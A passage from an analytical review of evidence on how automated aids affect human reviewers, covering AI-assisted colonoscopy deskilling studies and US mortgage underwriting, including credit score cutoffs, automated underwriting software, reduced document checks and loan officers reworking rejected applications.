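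The main objection is that the researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients and other trends as possible explanations for the result. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost clinical skill.

It is also unclear how much the decline matters to patients. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination as before and slightly more cancers (eight instead of six), but both are too uncommon for a firm comparison.

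Some critics accept the decline but dispute the word "deskilling". Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that when a tool does a task reliably, doctors practise it less and turn their attention elsewhere, such as to exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive.

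A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
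|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors appear to have kept some of their improvement, but this apparent gain nearly disappears after adjusting for which doctor did each examination. Three of these doctors, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did the fewest examinations after the AI was removed, so they counted for less in the group's later average.

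The Polish and Norwegian results are compatible. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. A doctor who had used AI the day before might still be waiting for it to mark the growths.

The difference could have other causes. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. If the Polish doctors were mostly missing very small growths, the Norwegian measure would not detect a similar loss.

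Research on learning gives further grounds for optimism. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their clinic introduced AI and found no decline in their unassisted detection rates. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But the doctors also gained three years of experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later did better on their own, though the study included only six doctors.

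### How quickly the effects appear and whether they reverse

| Effect | When it appeared | Evidence of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per case with better AI | During a task of about one hour | Nobody tested this |
| Missed defects after a reliable robot | After about an hour of inspection | Second inspectors in Cymek's later experiment searched slightly more of each image once the marks stopped |
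| Missed targets when targets are rare | Within laboratory sessions | Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection |
| Lower detection without AI in colonoscopy | Within three months | Norwegian doctors showed no loss after they stopped using AI |

Most of these effects appeared within hours, which looks more like a quick adjustment to new conditions than gradual erosion. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters' accuracy did not fall between the first and second halves of the task. The extra time recruiters spent per application with the weaker AI shrank from about 12 seconds to 8, but they may have become more efficient.

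A quick adjustment should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, though not every attempt to reverse it works. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets helped, and they also caused more false alarms. That pattern would be expected if the bursts made people more willing to report a target without making them better at telling targets from other objects. Planted test cases use a similar principle.

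None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens to someone who reviews approved files for ten years.

### Manual underwriting

Mortgage lending did have reviewers who worked with software for that long, but the evidence that lenders lost experienced manual underwriters is thin and mostly indirect. At one lender that Temkin and colleagues interviewed in 2000, experienced underwriters handled only the files that the software had not recommended. This would have kept them in practice on difficult cases but given newer staff fewer chances to learn from whole files. At Countrywide in 2007, processors who had not finished basic underwriting training took over work that underwriters had done. The shortage of experienced underwriters that Khoei cites was in car lending, more than two decades after mortgage lenders adopted the software.

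This evidence does not measure underwriters' skill. A lender can run short of experienced underwriters because they retire, applications suddenly increase or managers hire fewer of them, and those who remain may be as good as ever. No lender appears to have published a test of how well the same underwriters assess applications without seeing the software's decision, before and after years of using it.

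It is also unclear how much skill underwriters had to lose, since those in Freddie Mac's comparison showed little ability to rank loans by risk. The skills worth worrying about are those the software never replaced, such as recognising a forged document, questioning an inflated appraisal or telling whether a borrower's stated income makes sense.

A lender that had let its manual underwriters go could not recover their skills by switching off the software. It would have to hire and train new people, who would need to see many bad files before they could reliably recognise one. Because defaults are rare and often happen years later, this would take far longer than the few months the Norwegian doctors took to return to working without AI.

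## Did credit score cutoffs change how hard underwriters looked?

Lenders recorded which loans they made and which borrowers defaulted, but seldom how closely underwriters read each file. Economists have estimated that scrutiny indirectly, using a rule that led lenders to treat borrowers with a credit score of 619 differently from those with 620. The rule is the closest thing in mortgage lending to a natural experiment on whether a good first signal makes reviewers look less carefully.

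### Freddie Mac's letter of July 1995

A credit score reduces a person's credit report to one number. Most US mortgage lenders use the FICO score, named after the company Fair Isaac. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means the person is less likely to miss payments or go bankrupt in the next two years. The score leaves out income and assets.

In a July 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked lenders to use credit scores to decide how thoroughly to review a borrower's credit history. *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2011) quotes the letter's three levels of review.

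| Credit score | Level of review | What the underwriter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 660 | Basic | Check the file as far as needed to confirm that the borrower is willing to repay |
| 620 to 660 | Comprehensive | Examine all aspects of the credit history |
| Below 620 | Cautious | Examine all aspects in particular detail, and treat the score as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay unless there are extenuating circumstances |

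Freddie Mac mainly wanted more scrutiny of risky loans. Michael Stamper, the executive who sent the letter, worried that lenders short of business were finding ways to qualify borrowers they would have ignored eighteen months earlier, according to American Banker's *Agencies*. But the letter also allowed underwriters to review borrowers with good scores less closely. When Fannie Mae sent out a similar letter, American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* reported that supporters of credit scoring saw this as an advantage, because quick approval of easy loans would free time for harder ones. By 1997, if a borrower's score was above 660, Fannie Mae required lenders to check only that the credit history was complete.

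Both companies kept buying loans to borrowers with credit scores below 620. Lenders that sold loans to the companies had to follow the guidelines or risk losing the companies' business.

A high score is not quite a first-pass approval, because the lender receives a number rather than a decision. In American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, a Freddie Mac executive described scores as an aid to manual underwriting. But according to Bubb and Kaufman, the companies also built the cutoffs into their automated underwriting systems. The software calculated risk on a smooth scale, then applied extra rules to certain groups, such as borrowers below 620. A borrower at 620 was therefore noticeably more likely to get an "accept" than a similar borrower at 619, whose file was more likely to go to a human underwriter.

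### Comparing borrowers at 619 and 620

Credit scores are spread smoothly across the population, so about as many people score 619 as 620, and the two groups should be almost equally risky. If lenders treated them alike, the number of loans and the default rate would barely change from one score to the next. In a regression discontinuity study, researchers fit one curve to the loans below the cutoff and another to those above it, then measure the gap between the curves at the cutoff. A large gap suggests lenders changed their behaviour there, since the borrowers hardly differ.

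Bubb and Kaufman did this for about 14.5 million loans made from 2003 to 2007. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell more than 60 days behind within three years. The table converts their estimates of loan numbers into percentages. "Ordinary-sized" loans were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, and "jumbo" loans were too large.

| Loans and cutoff | Increase in number of loans | Default rate just below | Change in default rate (points) | Change in share of loans sold (points) |
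|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-sized, 620 | 36% | 23.2% | +3.3 | −0.6 |
| Ordinary-sized, 660 | 11% | 15.3% | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Jumbo, 620 | 84% | 31.2% | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Jumbo, 660 | 36% | 24.7% | +3.3 | +0.6 |

At both cutoffs, borrowers with slightly better scores defaulted more often, probably because lenders approved people just above the cutoff whom they would have turned away just below it.

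The figures give a rough idea of how likely those borrowers were to default. For every 100 ordinary-sized loans lenders made just below 620, they made 136 just above it. About 23 of the 100 defaulted, as did about 36 of the 136. If the 136 include 100 loans like the ones below the cutoff, the other 36 account for about 13 of the defaults, a rate of 36 percent. By the same calculation, about 37 percent of the extra loans at 660 defaulted, compared with 15 percent of loans just below that cutoff.

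Closer review therefore seems to have kept out unusually risky borrowers, though it also turned away nearly two who would have kept up their payments for each one who would have defaulted. Freddie Mac's underwriters did worse in the scorecard test, where the loans they rejected performed as well as the ones they accepted. But the calculation probably overstates how well the reviewers did. Bubb and Kaufman also found that loan terms changed at 620, including the size of the loan relative to the house's value and whether the borrower could pay only interest at first. If lenders offered riskier terms above the cutoff, some borrowers they would have approved on either side of it may have defaulted because of those terms.

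Paperwork is a more direct sign of how hard lenders looked. The share of low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little or no proof of income or assets, jumped at credit scores of both 620 and 660. One subprime lender announced on its website that every loan with a score below 620 needed a second review, however strong the rest of the application.

### Easier resale or less checking?

The jump at 620 first became well known as evidence on a different question, whether lenders become careless when they can sell their loans. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) used it to test this in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* They argued that private investors had adopted 620 as a rule of thumb, which made loans above it easier to sell. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less to lose from a default, so it has less reason to investigate things the buyer cannot see, such as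 how secure the borrower's job is.

Keys and colleagues studied more than a million subprime loans that lenders had sold to private investors between 2001 and 2006. Among low-documentation loans, they found about twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 were also 10 to 25 percent more likely to default, an increase of roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The number of fully documented loans doubled at 600 instead of 620, but their default rate did not rise there. Keys and colleagues took this as a sign that easy resale does less harm when the documents contain most of what a lender needs to know.

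This study's main weakness is that it covered only loans that lenders had sold. If lenders make twice as many loans at 620, they will also sell about twice as many, even if each loan is no easier to sell. Bubb and Kaufman also had data on loans that lenders kept, and found that the share sold barely changed at 620. When they applied the same method to the kept loans, the number of loans rose by about 41 percent at 620 and the default rate rose by 6.5 percentage points. By the original study's reasoning, this would show that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

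The 660 cutoff also fits the letter better. Keys and colleagues thought loans just above 660 were harder to sell than those just below, which should have made lenders more careful with them. But Bubb and Kaufman found more loans and more defaults above 660, as one would expect if lenders switched from a comprehensive review to a basic one.

Keys and colleagues anticipated the objection that lenders might use 620 for reasons unrelated to resale. They looked at Georgia and New Jersey, where laws against abusive lending briefly made it riskier to buy mortgages. While the strict versions of these laws were in force, the jump in the number of loans at 620 almost disappeared, and loans above the cutoff defaulted less often than loans below it. But default rates in the two states were similar on both sides of 620 before and after that period, so the laws had no jump in defaults to remove. The laws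 also restricted risky lending directly, which could have reduced defaults without affecting resale. Bubb and Kaufman compared the two states with their neighbours and found no sign that the laws had reduced the share of loans sold.

### The reply about separate markets

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, defended the resale explanation for subprime loans with low documentation. They argued that lenders sold more of these loans above the cutoff and sold them sooner. In an earlier version of the reply, they had objected that Bubb and Kaufman combined two separate markets, one where Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought loans and one where private investors did. Only the private investors followed the rule of thumb. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought most of the loans in the combined sample, so combining the markets could hide a real jump in resale among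 the privately sold loans.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, answered that the markets overlapped. About 18 percent of the ordinary-sized loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a loan that later changed hands may not have been available to both kinds of buyer when the lender approved it.

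Their results for each market are more convincing. Among loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, the default rate rose by 3.2 percentage points at 620, from 16.8 percent. In the jumbo market, where almost all buyers were private, defaults rose at 660 without a clear change in resale. Keys and colleagues did find that resale jumped at 620 among one lender's loans, but only by 1.7 points from over 90 percent, while the default rate rose by 10 points from about 12 percent. Such a small change in resale is unlikely to have nearly doubled defaults.

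Bubb and Kaufman also found that the cutoffs remained after the private market collapsed. In 2008 and early 2009, the number of loans still rose by about 45 percent at a score of 620. But Fannie Mae introduced minimum credit scores in 2008, with some exceptions, and a minimum score could produce a jump even if underwriters read every file equally carefully.

One factual disagreement remains, over whether defaults jumped among loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Keys and colleagues found no jump. Bubb and Kaufman, using data from the same supplier, could not reproduce that result, and they report that Keys and colleagues did not send their code when asked.

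The letter alone does not fully explain the jumps in the number of loans either. In 1997–2000 the number rose by only about 6 percent at 620, and that jump kept growing until 2009–2010. If lenders had simply obeyed the letter, most of the jump should have appeared early. The spread of automated underwriting may explain some of the later growth. The number of loans also jumped at 600, 680 and 700, which the letter did not set as cutoffs, so lenders or software companies apparently added rules of their own.

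On balance, Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation of the cutoffs. In the version of their article published in 2014, they conclude that the cutoffs cannot be used to determine how resale affects a lender's care. Easy resale may still have made lenders careless on both sides of 620, but comparing the two sides would not detect this or a general loosening of standards across the market.

### Why a sensible lender might use a cutoff

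Bubb and Kaufman offer a simple model in which it is rational for a lender's scrutiny to change suddenly between scores of 619 and 620, even though nothing important about the borrower does. The reason is that some parts of a review are all-or-nothing. A lender either interviews the applicant or does not, and either sends the file to an underwriter or does not.

In the model, a share *x* of the borrowers with a given score will repay, and the rest will repay nothing. Investigating an applicant costs *c*, as a fraction of the loan, and exposes a future defaulter with probability *s*. Investigation therefore saves the lender an average of (1 − *x*) × *s* per applicant. It is worthwhile only if that exceeds *c*, which means

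*investigate when x < 1 − c/s.*

Suppose investigating a $100,000 loan application costs $1,000 and exposes half of future defaulters. The lender should investigate borrowers whose chance of default is above 2 percent and approve safer borrowers without looking further. Investigation reduces the default rate just on the risky side of the cutoff from about 2 percent to about 1 percent, while the rate just on the safe side stays at about 2 percent. The safer borrowers near the cutoff therefore default twice as often, but the lender has made no mistake, because preventing one more default among them would take about $100,000 of investigations, as much as the default itself would cost.

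The model also has a lower cutoff, below which the lender rejects applicants without investigating them. If borrowers will pay back at most $1.10 for each dollar they borrow, a lender with these costs should reject anyone whose chance of default is above 15 percent.

This resembles Dell'Acqua's model, in which a reviewer checks the machine's answer only when it leaves enough doubt. In both, reviewers put in less effort after a favourable signal because the effort is less likely to be useful.

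The model shows that a cutoff can be sensible, but not that lenders chose the right one. In the model, investigating never leads a lender to reject a good borrower, so every extra loan made above the cutoff should default. In the rough calculation for ordinary-sized loans, only a little over a third did. Real underwriters seem to have rejected many good borrowers below the cutoffs, which made close review less valuable than in the model. Below 620, this may have been partly because Freddie Mac's letter told underwriters to count the score itself heavily against the borrower, which made them stricter as well as more thorough. At 660, the letter changed only the depth of the review, so the jump there is better evidence of how hard they looked.

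Lenders may also have underestimated how much they lost by looking less closely. Bubb and Kaufman found that interest rates rose by only about 0.06 percentage points at 620, while defaults rose by 3.3 points. They suggest that lenders who expected house prices to keep rising did not foresee how many of these borrowers would default. A single cutoff for everyone is also crude, as they acknowledge, because a borrower at 625 with almost no down payment may deserve a closer look than one at 615 who is paying half the price in cash.

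### Effort and anchoring

The cutoffs are good evidence that a favourable first signal reduced scrutiny, which let through loans that closer review would have stopped, but they are poor evidence of anchoring. The lender had decided in advance to put less effort into files above the cutoff, so an underwriter who gave a borrower at 665 a basic review was following instructions and may not have felt any more confident about the borrower.

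The software sometimes accepted a borrower with a credit score of 620 and referred a similar one at 619 to an underwriter, so a person assessed only the second borrower's risk. The jump in defaults therefore combines the effects of shorter human reviews and no human review, and loan records do not show how much each contributed.

The episode also suggests that instructions can change how carefully people look. In Skitka's flight simulator, telling students to check every instruction did not significantly change how many wrong instructions they followed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, by contrast, could audit loans, demand that lenders buy them back and stop doing business with lenders that broke the rules. They also put the cutoffs into the software, so lenders that used it followed them automatically.

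To find out whether underwriters were also anchored, researchers would need records of individual files, including rejected applications. The records would have to show each file's credit score, the software's recommendation, the level of review the lender required, the documents the underwriter opened and the time spent on them. They would also need to show whether a buyer had already agreed to take the loan, which would help settle the dispute about resale.

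Researchers could not use even these records to tell a biased judgement from a short review. To test the difference, a lender would have to give a random sample of files on both sides of each cutoff the same full review, and have half of the underwriters record a first judgement before they saw the score and the software's recommendation. If underwriters who saw a favourable score and recommendation first still approved more bad loans after reading the same documents, anchoring would be a likely explanation. If the difference disappeared once everyone did the full review, the jumps at 620 and 660 would probably be due to how much work lenders required.

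## Whose lending standards loosened between 1995 and 2008?

By 2006, American lenders were approving many borrowers they would have refused in 1994. Automated underwriting software may have applied looser rules than the manuals it replaced. Underwriters may have become more lenient about the files they read. Or lenders and regulators may have stopped requiring anyone to read some files, or to collect the documents that would have revealed a problem. Only the second would be a change in reviewers' standards, but all three would appear in lending records as more loans and, later, more defaults.

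The timing helps tell them apart. The first new rules came in 1994, a federal agency cut the duty to review in 1998, and low-documentation loans became much more common over the following years.

### New rules in Loan Prospector

Loan Prospector used new statistical rules from the start, while Desktop Underwriter mostly automated existing rules until about 1997. In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan use this difference to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of automation.

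Most lenders seem to have picked the automated underwriting system of the company that already bought their loans. A representative of Fleet Mortgage said that Fleet had started with Fannie Mae's system, Desktop Underwriter, largely because it sold about 60 percent of its business to Fannie Mae.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan studied about 675,000 home-purchase loans that the first users of the two systems made from 1992 to 1996. They compared loans that had the same year, ZIP code, borrower income group, and type of buyer. The records did not include borrowers' other debts, so they compared loan size with income. A loan of more than 2.5 times income would put a borrower with fairly heavy other debts above the traditional 36 percent limit on debt payments.

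After adoption, the share of loans above 2.5 times income rose by about 2 percentage points more at Loan Prospector lenders than at Desktop Underwriter lenders. The average share was 22 percent. The average loan grew by an extra 5 percent of the borrower's income, which would add $2,000 to a typical $80,000 mortgage for a household earning $40,000. The effect was close to zero for federally insured loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae, which had to meet other rules regardless of Loan Prospector's recommendation. This makes it less likely that Loan Prospector lenders were simply becoming more aggressive.

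Some borrowers gained much more than the average. In 1996 Kenneth Harney reported in The Washington Post that Loan Prospector had accepted borrowers whose debt payments took as much as 72 percent of their income. At first, such borrowers generally needed a strong credit score, a large down payment or substantial savings. By 1999, both companies appear to have allowed high debt-to-income ratios much more widely.

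The new rules also seem to have raised house prices. By 1996, prices had risen about 1.8 percent more in places where the early Loan Prospector lenders' market share was 4.4 percentage points higher. Price changes in these places had not differed before.

A 1.8 percent rise in prices is surprisingly large. If lenders with 4.4 percent of a market each lend about 2.5 percent more per loan, the average loan grows by only about 0.1 percent. The software must also have let in buyers whom lenders would once have refused, or rising prices must have encouraged more buying, or these areas must have differed in a way the researchers missed. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan did find that lenders denied fewer applications, and they accept that expectations may have added to the effect. They found no significant effect on prices when they ran the same test on similar lenders that had not adopted either system early.

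Their work also provides a weak test of whether an automated "accept" makes underwriters more lenient. Underwriters at early Desktop Underwriter lenders also saw an "accept", but the rules behind it had barely changed. If seeing an "accept" alone had loosened their standards, house prices might have risen where those lenders did business. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared those areas with areas served by similar lenders without the software and found no significant increase. But underwriters could have become careless about forged pay slips without visibly affecting house prices by 1996. The main comparison would also miss any carelessness equally common among users of both systems.

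### Debt-to-income limits and the boom of the 2000s

Foote and colleagues agree that the software loosened limits on debt payments in the 1990s, but they think the housing boom of the 2000s had a different cause. They base this on whose mortgages grew.

Limits on debt payments mainly restrict borrowing by people whose incomes are low relative to the homes they want. If lenders relax the limits, those people's mortgages should grow fastest, so the link between income and mortgage size should weaken. If people at all income levels instead borrow more because they expect house prices to rise, the link should stay about the same.

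In both federal lending records and a national housing survey, the link between income and mortgage size weakened during the 1990s, then stayed stable in the 2000s while mortgages grew at every income level. Foote and colleagues conclude that the software changed lending in the 1990s and that optimism about house prices drove the later boom. After 1994, home ownership also rose most among young people who had been to college. They tend to earn much more later in life, so a limit based on current income restricts them more than most borrowers.

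Government efforts to expand lending to poorer borrowers may have contributed, especially in the early 1990s. Foote and colleagues doubt they were the main cause, because the link between income and mortgage size stayed weak after the policies changed. Studies of the two best-known laws also found little effect.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that this reasoning could miss the software's contribution to the boom. In their data, Loan Prospector increased borrowing at all income levels, the pattern Foote and colleagues attribute to optimism. However, the margin of error for the differences between income groups is larger than the overall effect, so borrowing may have increased more among poorer borrowers. Their argument about timing is stronger. Foote and colleagues assumed lenders adopted the software as soon as it appeared, but usage did not jump until 1998, which fits the rise in national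 house prices better.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculate that the two systems could have raised national house prices by 16 percent between 1993 and 2005. They advise caution about this figure, which assumes that later adopters had the same effect as the first ones and that lenders found the extra money without pushing up interest rates. It also depends on the surprisingly large local estimate.

Optimism about house prices could also have loosened underwriters' standards, even without software. A borrower who loses a job can sell the house and repay the loan if the house is worth more than the debt, so an underwriter who expects prices to keep rising has less reason to worry about an insecure income. If Foote and colleagues are right, much of the leniency of the 2000s came from this mistaken expectation.

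### The end of a mandatory personal review

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US housing department (HUD), made the clearest reduction in underwriters' duty to review loans. The FHA insures lenders against default, typically on loans to borrowers with small down payments and lower credit scores. Its main procedure required an underwriter to personally review the appraisal and credit application for every loan, and to certify having done so.

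In May 1998, HUD allowed lenders to replace the personal review of a borrower's credit and ability to repay with an "accept" from approved software. HUD's *Single Family Mortgage Insurance; Electronic Underwriting* (2000) made the change final. An underwriter still had to review the property, and any file the software did not accept still went to a person. The lender had to certify that the data entered were accurate, but it could choose who signed the certification. The FHA decided what score a loan needed for an "accept".

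HUD received only one public comment, from an underwriter who thought it prudent to keep a qualified person signing off on each loan to make sure the information was sound. HUD replied that lenders would still be accountable for their data, and it left the rule unchanged.

HUD did not estimate how many bad loans the personal review had been stopping. Freddie Mac's comparison suggests that underwriters may have added little when they judged credit risk, but it did not test how often they caught false documents. From 1998, the FHA no longer required anyone to judge the credit of a borrower whom the software had accepted. Where lenders stopped making that judgment, greater leniency about credit among underwriters could not have caused any later increase in bad loans.

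### Missing pay slips and tax forms

Lenders also stopped collecting some of the documents underwriters used to check. For a salaried borrower, full documentation meant two years of tax forms from the employer and a current pay slip. After a favourable automated result, a lender might ask for only the pay slip. Tanta points out that this could also increase the income the lender counted, because the latest pay slip replaced a two-year average.

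Tanta distinguishes document waivers that lenders offer after reviewing the file from those that borrowers request at the start. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have exaggerated their incomes. If the lender waives documents for 400 applicants whose files look strong, and exaggeration is as common among them as among the rest, about 20 of the 400, or 5 percent, will have exaggerated. If applicants can request the waiver, most of those who exaggerated will want it. If 40 of them and 160 honest applicants ask for and receive one, 20 percent of the unchecked incomes are false. Borrowers who cannot count on a waiver also have more reason to be truthful.

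The software's verdict was also less reliable when borrowers asked not to document their income. The software assumed that the lender could verify any income entered, so a borrower could inflate their income, get an "accept", and then avoid producing the documents that would have exposed the lie. Tanta suggested requiring full documentation for a random selection of loans to discourage this, but saw no sign that the companies were doing so effectively.

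An underwriter reviewing one of these files might have been as strict as ever but still unable, without the documents, to tell an honest borrower from a dishonest one.

### Why default models stopped working

Less careful review can also make the software less accurate. Models that predict defaults rely on data from past loans, but only approved loans have a repayment record. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue that this is partly why forecasts for subprime mortgages were so inaccurate.

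Lenders can use both hard information, such as a credit score or the size of a down payment, and soft information, which they cannot easily prove to anyone else. For example, a loan officer might learn in an interview that the borrower is likely to lose their job, or discover that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. A lender that sells its loans has less reason to look for such problems, because investors cannot see them.

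Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same credit score and down payment. Of these, 900 have secure jobs and a 5 percent chance of default. The other 100 are about to lose their jobs and have a 50 percent chance.

1. Loan officers interview everyone and turn away 80 of the 100 applicants who are about to lose their jobs. The lender makes 920 loans, of which 55 default.
2. A statistician uses those loans to build a model. The records contain the credit score and down payment but nothing from the interviews, so the model predicts that 6 percent of such borrowers will default.
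3. The lender starts selling its loans and stops holding interviews. All 1,000 applicants in the next group, who are just like the first, get loans.
4. The model predicts 60 defaults, but 95 borrowers default.

| Lender's procedure | Loans made | Actual default rate | Predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews everyone | 920 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Interviews no one | 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.0% |

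The second group has the same recorded information as the first. The model was accurate only while loan officers turned away most of the worst risks.

The software's past accuracy may have depended on reviewers reading files carefully, so it may not justify reading them less carefully now. Loan Prospector's developers also used records of past loans, many of which underwriters had presumably screened by hand. Rajan and colleagues built their own model, so their study does not show whether Loan Prospector had the same problem.

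Rajan and colleagues studied subprime mortgages that lenders had made from 1997 to 2006 and sold to investors. Over that period, the share of all subprime loans sold to investors rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent. The share of the variation in interest rates explained by credit scores and loan-to-value ratios rose from about 3 percent to almost 50 percent. This suggests that lenders were using less soft information to set rates, although credit scores may also have become more accurate.

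The researchers fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later loans, where it predicted too few defaults every year. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted within two years, but the model predicted only about 6 percent. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom soft information should be most useful, and smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their income. A model fitted to earlier low-documentation loans and tested on loans from 1999 and 2000 had an average error of about zero.

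Falling house prices explain some of the later defaults. When Rajan and colleagues kept updating the model with newer loans and included the actual change in house prices after each loan, about half of the error remained.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, question whether default models failed because loans were sold to private investors. They studied millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including many from after 2008, when such sales had almost stopped. Both traditional and machine-learning models could still be very inaccurate for loans made in years other than those used to build them. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in the economy. Borrowers with the same credit scores and down payments may face steady jobs and rising house prices in one period, and layoffs and falling prices in another.

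Their results show that models can fail even when these sales do not grow, but they do not show that lenders screened borrowers as carefully in 2006 as in 1997. Rajan and colleagues found the pattern of errors one would expect if lenders had become less careful. However, borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments are also likely to suffer most in a downturn, so the pattern does not show whether lenders had become less careful.

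### Changing the figures until the loan passes

Hard information is also a weak point, because staff can change it. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a large European bank whose software automatically rejected consumer loans if their rating was too poor. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they entered the data themselves, so they could change the figures and try again.

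In one case from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The loan officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and existing debts of €23,000, and the software rejected the application by one rating step. The officer changed the income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. When the officer then corrected the debts to €19,000, the application failed again. The officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

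The bank paid loan officers bonuses for the loans they made, whether or not borrowers later defaulted. Across 242,011 applications from 2008 to 2010, loan officers made more attempts when the first one failed, and the number of attempts jumped right at the cutoff. When the bank made the cutoff stricter in January 2009, the jump moved to the new cutoff.

Some of the changes may have been honest corrections, but loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts was associated with a 10 to 15 percent higher default rate. Default rates were also higher when officers made the attempts in quick succession. The bank's official systems kept only the final attempt, so a reviewer who relied on them would not have known about the earlier rejections.

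When staff rework rejected files until they pass, later reviewers should defer less to the software's approval. In the earlier worked example, the software passed 95 percent of good loans and 20 percent of bad ones, so the right threshold for rejecting a file it had passed was 4.75. If staff rework half of the rejected files until they pass, 97.5 percent of good loans and 60 percent of bad ones get through, and the right threshold falls to about 1.6. A reviewer who doesn't know about the reworked files will be much too lenient, even if they have judged the software's accuracy correctly.

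Berg and colleagues studied European consumer loans made mostly after the US housing crash, so their results do not show how often American mortgage staff did this. But there is other evidence that US mortgage data became unreliable. Foote and colleagues cite research that found mortgage records overstated borrowers' incomes by around 15 to 20 percent in 2005 and 2006.

The bad data affected lending long after the crash. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, reports that Fannie Mae added undisclosed restrictions to Desktop Underwriter because inaccurate records made it hard to estimate how borrowers' incomes and debts affected default. Until mid-2017, the software approved about half of the applications in which debt payments exceeded 45 percent of income, a much lower rate than for other applications. Fannie Mae removed the restrictions in July 2017, after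 the data improved. Approvals rose, and Rahman found no noticeable increase in credit risk.

### Loan officers on volume bonuses

The best evidence that individual reviewers became more lenient comes from small-business lending. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studies a large US bank that changed the pay of about half of the loan officers in its New England division in January 2005. These officers gave up 20 percent of their salary in return for a bonus based on the value of their loans, the number of loans and the speed of their decisions, while the rest stayed on fixed salaries. The bank divided the officers according to which of two old personnel systems held their records. The assignment was not random, but the two groups had handled similar applications the year before.

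The officers on bonuses approved 31 percent more loans, and their loans were 15 percent larger. The recorded quality of the borrowers did not change, but the default rate rose by 24 percent. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that these officers approved applications that looked good on paper and ignored bad signs that the records did not capture. Credit scores predicted defaults well among the other officers' loans, but not among loans from the officers on bonuses.

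The bank kept all of these loans, so a plan to sell them cannot explain why officers became less careful. The officers also assessed the borrowers themselves, with no first-pass approval to defer to. The change in pay is the most likely cause, which supports the pressure view and shows that reviewers' decisions can become looser without any change in the software. The officers probably became less discriminating as well as more lenient, since someone who ignores what they learn in an interview is less able to recognise a risky borrower. Defaults rose even though the bank barred officers from the bonus scheme if reviewers found more than 5 percent of their approvals unsatisfactory.

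### How much of the crisis this evidence explains

The evidence of loosening is strongest for the software's rules, but those rules mainly explain looser lending in the 1990s. Loan Prospector probably contributed to the first stage of the housing boom by allowing larger mortgages, as did Desktop Underwriter after it adopted similar rules around 1997. The two systems explain much less about the subprime loans of the 2000s, because their original rules didn't cover most of those loans.

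Weaker screening probably explains some of the subprime defaults. In the study by Rajan and colleagues, half of the prediction error remained after the adjustment for house prices. That half is better treated as an upper limit on the effect of weaker screening than as an estimate of it, because it could include the effects of exaggerated incomes and other changes in borrowers that the records missed. The study also does not distinguish between underwriters who read files less carefully and lenders that stopped asking them to read the files.

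None of this evidence shows how much an automated "accept" changed the judgement of underwriters who still read the files. That verdict may have made them more lenient, but looser rules, fewer checks, volume bonuses and optimism about house prices could have produced the loosening that researchers measured on their own.

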